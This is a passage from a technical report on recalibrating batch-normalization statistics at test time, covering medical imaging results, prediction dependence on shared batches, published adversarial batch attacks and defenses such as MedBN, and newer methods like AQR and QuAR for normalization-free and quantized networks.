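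The second gain is surprisingly large. The score on T1-weighted scans rose from 6.8 to 51.1 percent without the entropy loss, even though fluid is bright in T2-weighted scans and dark in T1-weighted ones, and recalibration cannot reverse the order of a channel's activations. The stored statistics may have fitted the T1-weighted scans so badly that later layers received almost no usable signal.

According to the paper's text, OSUDA outperformed SIFA, a method that uses the source images, but the paper's table shows this only for T1-weighted scans. SIFA's average was 59.3 percent, higher than OSUDA's. The best method, which also used the source images, reached 66.1 percent, so access to them was a clear advantage in this test.

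Patients in the first test differed in tumor grade. Low- and high-grade tumors differ in size and position, so the share of pixels in each class differs between the grades. Recalibration still improved the Dice score by 2.3 points, while a competing method that assumes equal shares improved it by only 0.1. But the network only had to outline the tumor. If it had to determine the grade, new statistics computed on low-grade patients alone could remove the differences the network would need to tell the grades apart.

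*Memory Consistent Unsupervised Off-the-Shelf Model Adaptation for Source-Relaxed Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) keeps the same exponentially decreasing weight on the stored statistics and also needs no source images.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons give a less favorable picture of complete replacement. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) compares methods that adapt a medical segmentation network to one scan at a time. Its results include prediction-time batch normalization, a blend of the kind Schneider and colleagues used, and Tent:

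| Method | Dice score | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Target statistics only | 0.628 | 20.0 |
| Tent | 0.628 | 20.0 |
| Blend of stored and target statistics | 0.656 | 13.5 |

The Hausdorff distance measures the largest gap between the predicted and true boundaries, so lower is better. Blending was better on both measures, which agrees with the results for single images on ImageNet-C. Training the affine parameters with Tent made almost no difference. The highest Dice score of any method compared was 0.661, only slightly above the simple blend. Scores varied greatly between scans, with standard deviations of about 0.22.

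*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) tests 20 adaptation methods on seven types of medical images, including MRI, ultrasound, chest X-rays and pathology slides, with the same preprocessing and comparable networks. Several methods became much worse when the difference between centers or devices was large, so a bigger scanner effect may not always leave more for adaptation to recover.

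*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) examines whether the explanations for a network's predictions remain stable after adaptation. It adapts five networks to each Camelyon17 hospital separately, with 59,000 to 147,000 patches per hospital. Two of the networks are convolutional, two are transformers, and one is a large model trained on pathology images. Treating the hospitals separately is useful because an average over all five hospitals could hide a failure at one of them.

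This pathology study and the 20-method benchmark are both retrospective because they use existing datasets. A prospective study would choose the network and the recalibration rule in advance, then apply them to new patients as they arrived. It would test conditions that shuffling a dataset removes, such as a morning clinic for one disease, a scanner repair halfway through the month, or a patient who needs a result before enough images have been collected.

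### What to know before recalibrating at a new site

The number of images can be misleading when many come from the same patient or slide. Suppose a channel's average varies between slides with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and its activations vary between patches of one slide with variance $\sigma_w^2$. With $m$ patches from each of $s$ slides, the expected squared error of the hospital's estimated mean is

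$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{s}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{sm}$$

Suppose the variance between slides, $\sigma_b^2$, is 0.2 and the variance within a slide, $\sigma_w^2$, is 0.8. Ten thousand patches from a single slide give a typical error of 0.45, while 100 patches spread evenly over ten slides give 0.17. Adding more patches from the same slide hardly reduces the error. An operator should therefore measure sample size by the number of patients or slides, and collect images from many of them before fixing a hospital's statistics.

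This calculation assumes that one set of statistics suits the whole hospital. If staining varies greatly between slides, separate statistics for each slide may fit better, but then a mostly tumor slide has a severe label shift. The best grouping depends on whether slides differ more in staining or in tissue.

The images should also come from one device and protocol. If a hospital has two scanners that shift a channel in opposite directions, pooling their images resembles the mixture of corruptions in which recalibration lost almost all of its benefit. An operator can usually sort the images by scanner using the file header. The operator should repeat the check after a repair, a software update or a change of stain supplier, any of which can make earlier statistics out of date.

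Differences between the patients are the hardest to establish. They can determine whether recalibration helps, as Vianna and colleagues found when all their target patients had fatty liver. Hospital records may show that a disease is more common at the new site, but you can't tell from the images alone how much of a change in the statistics is due to that difference.

One possible solution is to compare similar patients. In the scanner example, healthy patches average 0 on the old machine and 1 on the new one, so healthy patches alone are enough to measure the scanner's effect. Results on RxRx1 give this idea some support. Of the 308 usable wells on each plate, 31 are controls that are the same on every plate. When Sypetkowski and colleagues standardized the input images with statistics from each plate's controls, an ordinary network reached 73.4 percent accuracy, the same as with statistics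 from all the plate's images.

That experiment changed pixel values, not the statistics of internal layers. In a hospital, someone would also have to identify comparable healthy patients, and the scanner would have to affect healthy and diseased tissue in the same way. Still, a small set of matched images may be safer than a large unselected set.

The most direct check is to run the network on a small labeled sample from the new site, once with the stored statistics and once with the target statistics, and compare its errors separately for patients with and without the disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a tumor, and recalibration causes the network to miss 20 more of them while avoiding 40 false alarms. Overall accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but the network misses an additional 40 percent of the tumors.

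## Predictions that depend on the rest of the batch

With prediction-time batch normalization, the prediction for a scan can change with the other scans in the batch. This makes individual results hard to reproduce, and on a shared service it lets one user change the predictions other users receive. A hospital that computes its statistics once and keeps them gets the same prediction for a scan every time it runs the network.

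### One unusual image in a small batch

Suppose a channel has one activation per image, and a batch of four images has the values 0, 2, 2 and 4. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ the last image has a normalized value of 1.41. Now a fifth image with an activation of 22 joins the batch:

| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | An activation of 4 becomes |
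|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0, 2, 2, 4, 22 | 6 | 8.10 | −0.25 |

If the network outputs "dog" whenever this value is positive, it no longer classifies the fourth picture as a dog, although neither the picture nor the weights have changed. With stored statistics, the fifth picture would not have affected this prediction.

Larger batches weaken the effect. Adding the same value to a batch of 200 images with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 moves the mean by only 0.1. It still raises the standard deviation from 1.41 to 1.99, because the variance squares each deviation. The activation of 4 is then normalized to 0.95 instead of 1.41. In a convolutional layer, each image supplies many values per channel, so one extreme value has little effect on the statistics, but an unusual image can have extreme values at most of its positions.

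This dependence can also make accuracy estimates less precise. Nado and colleagues note that errors within a batch are no longer independent, and conjecture that in the worst case the precision depends on the number of batches rather than the number of images. For 50,000 images in batches of 100, the margin of error could then be up to ten times as wide as usual. They expect the effect to be modest when batches are small compared with the test set.

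### Detector heads

Wu and Johnson write the property as a formula. For a batch-normalization layer $f$ and two batches $X_1$ and $X_2$,

$$f([X_1, X_2]) \neq [f(X_1), f(X_2)]$$

where the brackets join batches together. They object that predicting with batch statistics is "often not a legitimate algorithm", because the network no longer judges each sample independently. Their objection is not about accuracy. For a ResNet-50 that had normalized images in pairs during training, batch statistics at prediction time lowered the error by about 6.5 points more than exact stored statistics did.

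They make an exception for some object detectors. An R-CNN detector first proposes regions of an image that may contain objects, and its head then classifies each region. A single image supplies hundreds of regions, so the head can normalize over a large batch without using any other image. The predictions for these regions depend on one another but not on other images.

Wu and Johnson tested this with Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object. They added batch normalization to its heads and measured average precision for the predicted boxes:

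| Images normalized together in training | Stored statistics | Statistics of the image's own regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.1 | 41.3 |
| 1 | 30.7 | 41.5 |

They attribute the score of 30.7 to the head overfitting to patterns specific to regions from one image, which disappear when the head uses stored statistics. The same detector without normalization in its heads scored 41.1, so using the region statistics mainly reverses a drop in score that batch normalization had caused.

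The same reasoning could apply to other inputs that belong together, such as the frames of one user's video. The predictions would still depend on one another, but not on any other user's data. Label shift would remain a problem, since one video may show only one kind of object.

### Reusing the first batch's statistics

Recalibration keeps most of its benefit even when the statistics come from a different batch than the one being predicted. Nado and colleagues computed statistics on the first batch of 500 images for each corruption and severity, then reused them for all later batches. On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, performance was only marginally worse than with new statistics for every batch. Benz and colleagues similarly compute the statistics once, from 32 images.

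After the first batch, each prediction depends only on the image and a fixed set of numbers, which the operator can store to reproduce any later decision. But the first batch now affects every later prediction, so an unrepresentative one keeps lowering accuracy. The operator also has to notice when conditions change. In the experiment, the benchmark's corruption and severity labels showed where each new condition began, but a deployed camera provides no such label when it starts to rain.

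### The test-batch and batch-independent protocols

*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* defines two ways of evaluating a network across several domains. The network trains on labeled domains one after another, then adapts to a preview, a stream of unlabeled images from the domain it will train on next. It must then classify mixed batches of images from all of these domains, with no indication of which domain each image comes from.

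The *test-batch* protocol normalizes each image with the statistics of its evaluation batch. In the *batch-independent* protocol, nothing in the evaluation batch may affect the normalization, so a network adapted in the usual way keeps the statistics from the preview. Its score is the same whether the batches are mixed or sorted by domain.

The paper gives these accuracies, in percent, for ResNets that kept no images from earlier domains:

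| Normalization during evaluation | Domains already trained on | Preview domain |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation to the preview | 50.6 | 30.4 |
| Preview statistics for every image | 39.3 | 56.4 |
| Statistics mixed for each image by its estimated domain | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| Batch statistics, with batches sorted by domain | 64.7 | 56.7 |

The first three rows follow the batch-independent protocol. The last row is an ideal case, because it requires knowing each image's domain. The table averages results over six benchmarks and summarizes many adaptation methods, some of which also train weights. The last row covers only two of those methods.

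Switching from the batch-independent to the test-batch protocol removes much of the damage to the older domains, because their images now contribute to the statistics. Some damage remains, since the statistics of a mixed batch fit no single domain well. The same network scores clearly higher when each batch contains a single domain, so under the test-batch protocol the score depends partly on how the evaluator grouped the images. The paper therefore treats normalizing with the evaluation batch as a further adaptation to the test data and uses the batch-independent protocol for its main results.

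The second row also shows that making predictions independent of the batch is not enough. Its predictions are all reproducible, but the older domains lose 11 points because their images are normalized with another domain's statistics. Mixing the statistics separately for each image avoids this loss and keeps nearly all of the gain on the preview domain.

### Malicious images in a shared batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that an attacker can exploit batch dependence. The attacker submits specially prepared images to a service that groups many users' images into batches. These images change the batch statistics so that the network misclassifies another user's unaltered image. The attack would have no effect if the network used stored statistics.

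In one version, the attacker tries to give one chosen image a particular wrong label. Wu and colleagues used batches of 200 with corruptions of medium severity. Success rates against prediction-time batch normalization, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | 10 malicious images (5%) | 20 malicious images (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 25.9 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.8 | 93.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 99.5 | 100 |

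On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images raised the attack's success rate to 92.8 percent. Methods that also train weights offered little protection. For example, ten malicious images succeeded against Tent in 98.7 percent of the ImageNet-C trials.

Another version of the attack tries to cause as many errors as possible. With 20 malicious images in a batch of 200, the error on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8 to 79.0 percent. With stored statistics, the network's error on the same benchmark is about 61 percent averaged over all severities, so an attack can raise the error by more than recalibration lowers it.

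An operator may not notice the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, Wu and colleagues kept the attack's success rate above 75 percent while lowering accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points. They also made the changes to the malicious images almost invisible, and with 32 such images the attack succeeded nearly every time on ImageNet-C.

These results assume an attacker who knows the network's weights and can see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider. An outsider who knows neither would find the attack harder, so the figures describe a worst case.

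Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks that used few malicious images, but attacks with 32 in a batch of 200 still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. Blending the stored statistics with the batch statistics gives partial protection, as does using only stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack changes the statistics most. Together, the two roughly halved the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

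Fixed target statistics would prevent this attack more directly. If the operator computes them from images it collected itself, users' images can't change them. If the operator computes them from the first batch of users' images, an attacker with an image in that batch could affect all later predictions.

### MedBN: the median instead of the mean

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, proposed a defense that keeps batch statistics but makes them harder to manipulate. For each channel, the layer computes

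$$\eta=\mathrm{median}(x), \qquad \rho^2=\mathrm{mean}\big((x-\eta)^2\big)$$

and uses $\eta$ and $\rho^2$ in place of the batch mean and variance. One sufficiently extreme value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes. The median always stays within the range of the benign values, as long as these are in the majority.

In the five-image example, the median is 2 with or without the extreme value. But the variance is still an average, and the value of 22 raises $\rho$ to 9.03. The activation of 4 becomes 0.22, so it keeps its sign but loses most of its magnitude. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which gave a strong defense but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

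They used batches of 200 at the highest corruption severity, with 40 malicious images on the two CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C. The table compares the mean and the median in prediction-time batch normalization, in percent:

| Benchmark | Attack success on one image, mean → median | Error under a general attack, mean → median | Error without an attack, mean → median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9 → 19.2 | 31.0 → 22.3 | 14.9 → 15.2 |
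| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8 → 2.8 | 59.8 → 48.6 | 40.1 → 40.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8 → 0.4 | 81.5 → 69.7 | 66.6 → 69.6 |

MedBN raises error on clean batches slightly on CIFAR but by almost 3 points on ImageNet-C. These figures imply that it lowers average error on ImageNet-C only when more than about a fifth of the batches are under a general attack, and on CIFAR-10-C only when more than about 3 percent are. A service that must protect individual users from targeted errors may accept the higher error on clean batches even when attacks are much rarer.

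MedBN also works with very small batches. In a street-scene segmentation test with three images per batch, one of them malicious, an attack on a single pixel's label succeeded 69.2 percent of the time with the mean and never with the median. Without an attack, using the median lowered mean intersection over union from 25.4 to 24.2 percent.

The protection weakens as the attacker controls more of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack success rate against MedBN rose from 7.1 percent with 10 malicious images to 38.3 percent with 80. A running average with 80 percent of its weight on past statistics protected about as well as MedBN on this dataset. With 40 malicious images, it lowered the success rate to 18.2 percent without the median and 8.7 percent with it. The earlier batches in this test were benign, but the running average gave similar protection when every batch contained malicious images.

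Park and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew that the service used MedBN. They also tried an attack designed to evade MedBN by keeping the median of the malicious activations close to that of the benign ones. Against Tent with MedBN, this attack succeeded 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent for the standard attack. This is weak evidence for the defense, because the new attack was also much less successful against ordinary batch normalization (31.9 percent instead of 72.4). An attack aimed at the variance would be a more demanding test, since the variance is the part of MedBN that a few extreme values can still change.

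### Attacks and defenses in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks need less information. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) lists three attacks from 2024 and 2025 that work without access to other users' images. The attacker in the paper's own method knows the original network, but not other users' images or the adaptation method. The attacker's images must still be in the same batch as the victim's.

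Nguyen and Nguyen's attack is also harder to detect than earlier targeted attacks, which tended to affect every image similar to the victim's, so one label would suddenly become common. Their attack makes the network misclassify only images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch on an object. They report a success rate of about 90 percent, while the overall mix of predictions stays close to normal, so an operator without labels can't rely on that mix to reveal an attack. They also report that the attack withstands existing defenses.

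*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, in which each participant adapts a shared network to its own data during use. Keeping users' batches separate may therefore not protect them if their adapted networks later influence one another.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, defend against attacks by classifying each image together with several blurred or otherwise altered copies. They discard the version whose features agree least with the others and average the predictions for the rest, giving more weight to versions that agree. The alterations weaken an attacker's small pixel changes, so when an image is malicious, the discarded version should often be the original. They report better accuracy under attack on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, with competitive accuracy on clean images. But the method measures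 agreement over the whole batch, so each prediction still depends on the other images.

Another approach is to adapt to one image at a time. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) report that their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C with batches of one. The method updates the network as images arrive and keeps one earlier input per predicted class in memory, so its predictions can still depend on what other users submitted before. Full independence from other users' inputs requires resetting the network after each image, as AugBN does, or fixing the statistics in advance.

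### Does batch normalization itself make networks easier to attack?

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that batch normalization makes networks more vulnerable to an attacker's small changes to the image being classified. This vulnerability does not require a shared batch, so returning to stored statistics would not remove it.

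Galloway and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization and compared their accuracy on attacked images. For a small VGG network on CIFAR-10, batch normalization raised clean accuracy from 87.9 to 88.7 percent but lowered accuracy under one attack from 52.9 to 35.7 percent. Among four pairs of pretrained ImageNet networks, the versions with batch normalization lost 8.5 to 11 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's first five choices) under attack. Galloway and colleagues suggest that normalization discards information about the distances between inputs. They did not intend the experiments as a formal security evaluation, and stronger attacks could change the size of the gap.

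## Networks without batch normalization (2020–2026)

Some networks, including most vision transformers, normalize each image on its own. Their prediction for an image does not depend on the rest of the batch, and they have no stored statistics that could go out of date, so recalibration has nothing to replace. Noise or a new camera still changes their activations, however. To correct this, researchers record the source statistics separately and insert a correction into the trained network.

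### Which values share a mean

All common normalization layers subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. They differ in which activations they average over. For a batch of 32 images, in a convolutional layer with 64 channels and a 7 × 7 grid, the choices are:

| Layer | What shares one mean and variance | Values averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | One channel, all positions, all images | 1,568 |
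| Instance normalization | One channel, all positions, one image | 49 |
| Group normalization (32 groups) | Two channels, all positions, one image | 98 |
| Layer normalization | All channels, all positions, one image | 3,136 |

In a vision transformer, layer normalization usually averages over the channels of a single image patch. The last three layers do the same calculation in training and prediction, so they usually store no means or variances.

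Normalizing each image removes some shifts, but it can also spread a shift in one channel to the others. Suppose four channels have activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 at one position. Layer normalization turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a corruption doubles all four activations, the output stays the same. But if the corruption adds 4 to the first channel only, the output becomes 0, −1.41, 0 and 1.41. Every channel has the wrong value, including the three that the corruption left alone. Recalibration would remove the added 4 completely, because it treats each channel separately.

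Instance normalization would remove it too, but would also remove real differences between images, such as one having far more vertical edges than another.

### GroupNorm and Fixup on corrupted and natural images

Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets with group normalization and with Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights so that a network can train without normalization layers. They compared their mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C (lower is better) with those of batch-normalized networks:

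| Network | Batch normalization, stored | Batch normalization, recalibrated | Group normalization | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 67.6 |

Before adaptation, the networks without batch normalization are 1 to 5 points better. Differences in training could explain part of this gap, since the batch-normalized ResNet-50 was a public model and the researchers trained the others themselves. Recomputing the statistics on target data then puts the batch-normalized networks ahead by 7 to 10 points.

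The order changes when the target images have little in common. These are the error rates of the ResNet-50s, in percent:

| Target images | Batch normalization, stored | Batch normalization, recalibrated | Group normalization | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 78.2 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions mixed | 61.1 | 60.9 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 |

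On ObjectNet, group normalization beats the recalibrated network by 5.2 points, so someone who expects varied photographs may gain more by choosing a different network than by recalibrating. On ImageNet-R, whose artworks share some changes in style, the recalibrated network is best, and Fixup does worse than batch normalization with stored statistics.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalization is not what makes networks vulnerable to corruptions. They suggest that networks without it experience the same internal shift, but that the shift is harder to fix because the weights absorb it and no layer exposes it. The scores support the first point. If mismatched stored statistics were the whole problem, a network without stored statistics should score close to 62.2, but Fixup only gets down to 72.0. The second point is an inference, since they compared error rates and did not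 measure the shift inside these networks.

### Adding the missing statistics

If someone has recorded a channel's source mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, a correction can map target activations back to them anywhere in a network:

$$\hat{x}=(x-\mu_t)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}+\mu_s$$

Ordinary recalibration is a special case. Putting this correction in front of a batch-normalization layer that keeps its stored statistics gives

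$$\frac{\hat{x}-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}=\frac{x-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

which is what the layer would compute with target statistics. The practical difference is that a batch-normalized network comes with $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$. For other networks, someone has to run source images through the model before deployment.

### Adaptive quantile recalibration

Mehrbod and colleagues record more than two numbers per channel. Their adaptive quantile recalibration (AQR) passes 10,000 training images through the network and stores 101 percentiles of each channel, from the minimum to the maximum, measured just after the normalization layer. No labels are necessary. At prediction time, it computes the same percentiles for the current batch. An activation $x$ between the target percentiles $p^t_j$ and $p^t_{j+1}$ becomes

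$$\hat{x}=p^s_j+\frac{x-p^t_j}{p^t_{j+1}-p^t_j}\,\big(p^s_{j+1}-p^s_j\big)$$

where $p^s$ are the stored source percentiles. Suppose the 90th and 91st percentiles are 4.0 and 4.4 on the target, and 1.2 and 1.3 on the source. An activation of 4.1 lies a quarter of the way between the first two, so it becomes 1.225.

Matching percentiles can undo distortions that a shift and a rescaling cannot. If a corruption squares the activations 1, 2 and 3, they become 1, 4 and 9. Matching percentiles restores the original values, whereas matching the mean and standard deviation gives 1.09, 1.84 and 3.07. The second result is close to the original, so matching the extra percentiles may add little.

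Mehrbod and colleagues prove that with unlimited data their method recovers every activation exactly, provided the corruption applies a fixed, increasing function to each channel. Noise violates this condition because it can change two equal activations by different amounts. The theorem also does not guarantee correct predictions.

The minimum and maximum over 10,000 images are much more extreme than those of a small batch, so Mehrbod and colleagues estimate them from small samples. They draw 100 source values, record the smallest and largest, repeat this 1,000 times and store the average minimum and maximum. For a batch-normalized ResNet-50 with batches of 128, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 30.8 to 33.7 percent. Cutting off everything beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles reduced it to 3.4 percent, so accuracy evidently depends heavily on a few extreme activations.

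At the highest severity, with batches of 128, the accuracies on ImageNet-C were (in percent):

| Network | No adaptation | Batch means and variances | AQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 19.4 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 32.6 | not tested | 36.2 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on a larger dataset | 40.6 | not tested | 45.6 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet only | 24.6 | not tested | 29.0 |

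For the batch-normalized network, plain recalibration provides 92 percent of AQR's gain. Mehrbod and colleagues did not make this comparison for the other networks because they consider plain recalibration applicable only to batch normalization, but the correction in the previous subsection would have worked in all four networks. Their other baselines, Tent and SAR, train some of the weights. Both were reset for every batch and took only one training step, so it is no surprise that they barely changed the group-normalized network.

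AQR can also reduce accuracy when there is little to correct. At the lowest severity, it lowered the group-normalized network's accuracy from 70.6 to 69.0 percent, although accuracy reached 70.8 percent with batches of 512.

Label shift should harm AQR more than it harms recalibration. In the dog example from the first section, dogs make up 10 percent of the source data and half of the target data. Matching percentiles gives source-like dog values only to the top 10 percent of target activations, so with one activation per image, at most one dog in five keeps a normal dog signal. These experiments could not reveal the problem because ImageNet-C has equal numbers of every class.

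### Moment recalibration in quantized transformers

Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026) return to means and standard deviations in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*. Their method, QuAR, adapts vision transformers that store weights and activations at low precision to save memory and computation.

A quantizer rounds each activation to one of a fixed set of levels, chosen on source data. With levels 0.5 apart, a channel that ranges from −2 to 2 uses nine of them. If a corruption halves that range, the channel uses only five levels and loses about one bit of resolution, because activations that used to round to different levels now round to the same one. In a six-bit transformer on ImageNet-C, a fifth of the channels at the corrected quantizers lost at least half a bit. Shift therefore reduces accuracy more at low precision. From clean to corrupted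 images, accuracy fell by 28.7 points at full precision and by 48.4 points at three bits.

QuAR corrects each activation just before the quantizer rounds it:

$$\hat{x}=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\left[(x-\mu_t)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}+\mu_s\right]$$

The strength $\lambda$ blends the original activation with the corrected one, whereas the earlier methods blend two sets of statistics. In the camera example, where an activation of 4 should have been 1, a strength of 0.5 gives 2.5.

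The procedure is as follows:

1. Before deployment, pass 12,800 clean, unlabeled source images through the network and store each channel's mean and standard deviation.
2. Within the last four of the transformer's twelve blocks, correct the input of every quantized layer with $\lambda=0.5$. The target statistics come from earlier batches only, and the current batch updates them afterwards.
3. Correct the final features before the classifier with $\lambda=1$, this time including the current batch.

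The running estimate starts at the source statistics, which count as one batch of images (the prior strength $N$ in this report's terms). QuAR also limits the ratio $\sigma_s/\sigma_t$ to between 1/3 and 3, so a nearly constant channel cannot produce a huge correction.

Average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, in percent, was:

| Method | 3 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
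| No adaptation | 28.4 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 54.4 |
| NEO (recenters the final features) | 31.9 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| QuAR, final features only | 31.4 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| QuAR, last four blocks only | 35.3 | 52.9 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Full QuAR | 36.0 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 60.4 |

The three- and four-bit models use a different quantization method from the six- and eight-bit models, which is why four bits do almost as well as six. NEO, the simplest competitor, provides about half of QuAR's gain at three, four and six bits and a larger share at eight. The rest comes from correcting activations inside the network, mostly their spread. At six bits, correcting the means in the last four blocks gained 0.85 points over correcting the final features alone, and also correcting the standard deviations gained another 2.30.

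Cha and colleagues attribute the advantage to applying the correction at the quantizer inputs. At six bits, accuracy was 53.4 percent with the correction there and 51.1 percent with it at the blocks' outputs. The two versions also differ in the number of places corrected, sixteen at the quantizer inputs and four at the blocks' outputs. Still, the difference in accuracy grew from 1.8 points at eight bits to 3.1 at three, as expected if their explanation is right.

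Their measurements also supply the evidence missing from the 2020 comparison. At the sixteen corrected places in the layer-normalized network, the channel means and standard deviations on corrupted images clearly differed from the source values. QuAR reduced this mismatch by 56 percent, and accuracy rose. The shift therefore persists despite layer normalization, and a correction can reduce it if the source statistics have been recorded.

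QuAR takes 6.6 milliseconds per image instead of 6.0. SPA, which trains weights during use, was more accurate at six bits (59.1 percent), but it took five times as long as the unadapted model and needed 23 GB of memory.

### Two moments or a hundred percentiles

Cha and colleagues compared QuAR with their own implementation of AQR on the six-bit transformer, because no public code existed. The last column of the table shows a version of QuAR that uses only the current batch's statistics inside the blocks, as AQR does:

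| Batch size | No adaptation | AQR | QuAR | QuAR, current batch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 18.7 | 54.3 | 38.1 |
| 64 | 47.7 | 51.4 | 54.4 | 52.4 |

With batches of 64, removing the running estimate eliminates about two thirds of QuAR's advantage. The test may also underestimate AQR, since this implementation used the raw minimum and maximum instead of the averaged extremes that Mehrbod and colleagues recommend. The two methods also make their corrections in different places. The results therefore don't show that two moments are better than percentiles, but they provide no evidence that percentiles are worth the extra storage and computation.

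A running estimate also protects against short runs of one class. When Cha and colleagues sorted ImageNet-C almost entirely by class, QuAR was 54.7 percent accurate, while statistics from the current batch alone gave 23.9 percent. But their stream eventually included every class. A clinic that sees only one disease would have a permanent label shift, which averaging over time cannot remove.

On natural shifts, the six-bit model's accuracy rose from 40.1 to 45.7 percent on sketches but only from 55.9 to 56.6 percent on ImageNet-R, where NEO reached 57.3 percent. Correcting at full strength lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R below the unadapted model's.

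### Late blocks in transformers, all layers in ResNets

Both methods work on transformers trained for ImageNet only when they leave the early blocks alone:

| Blocks corrected | AQR, full precision (%) | QuAR, 6 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 47.7 |
| Early | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| Late | 63.7 | 53.4 |
| All | 36.3 | 31.9 |

"Early" and "late" each mean half the network for AQR and four blocks for QuAR. The QuAR figures here exclude the correction of the final features, and the AQR column is for medium severity.

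Cha and colleagues attribute the collapse to the many quantizers that follow an early correction, each of which can compound the correction's errors. Quantizers cannot be the only cause, because AQR collapsed in a network without them. Mehrbod and colleagues blame the bypass around each block, which both networks have.

Convolutional networks respond differently to correction. AQR improved the group-normalized ResNet-50 by correcting every layer. Cha and colleagues applied QuAR to the last stage and final features of a six-bit version. Accuracy rose from 30.1 to 31.4 percent at the usual strength of 0.5 and to 33.9 percent at 0.25, but fell to 26.5 percent at full strength. Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss in 2020 when they fully recalibrated only the last layer of a ResNet. The best strength therefore depends on the network, and finding it requires labeled images.

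### Where the original method still applies

Recalibration still applies to any network with batch-normalization layers, and research from 2025 and 2026 continues to use these layers for small models and sensor data. Examples from earlier sections are Touko and colleagues' recognizer for muscle signals, Biswas's network-intrusion detector, and Shao and colleagues' ResNet-50 for classifying speech. Maharana and colleagues' 2026 survey also lists adapting the normalization layers as one kind of parameter-efficient method. These examples all come from research, so they don't show how many products in use contain batch-normalization layers.

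Microcontrollers, the tiny, cheap processors found in sensors and appliances, are the clearest case of hardware that still runs batch-normalized networks. Cha and colleagues describe FORGE, a 2026 method for convolutional networks on microcontrollers that compute only with integers. Such networks often no longer contain a separate normalization layer. At prediction time the layer only computes $y=ax+b$, so software can fold it into the preceding convolution by multiplying the filter's weights by $a$ and adjusting its offset.

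Folding removes the stored statistics from the model, but recalibration remains possible if the affine parameters survive. On source data, a batch-normalized channel has a mean of about $\beta$ and a standard deviation of about $|\gamma|$. If the folded convolution's output has mean $m_t$ and standard deviation $s_t$ on the target, then

$$\hat{y}=|\gamma|\,\frac{y-m_t}{s_t}+\beta$$

gives the same result as recalibrating the original layer. FORGE likewise renormalizes the outputs of folded convolutions with the statistics that belong to the affine parameters.

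Some networks that run on small devices do not use batch normalization, however. Cha and colleagues ran their quantized transformer on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory, where QuAR increased the running time by 7 percent.

The newer methods are not clearly better for networks with batch normalization. QuAR raised the accuracy of a six-bit batch-normalized ResNet-50 from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. In Mehrbod and colleagues' tests, plain recalibration raised the accuracy of an unquantized one from 19.4 to 32.5 percent. Recalibration is simpler, needs no source images, and produced the larger gain, though the two results involve different precisions and sets of corruptions.

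For a transformer, the main obstacle is getting those images, which may not be hard. With statistics from only 512 clean images, QuAR reached 52.9 percent at six bits, compared with 54.4 percent from 12,800. A developer could record the statistics once and publish them with the model. For QuAR, they take up about 170 KB.
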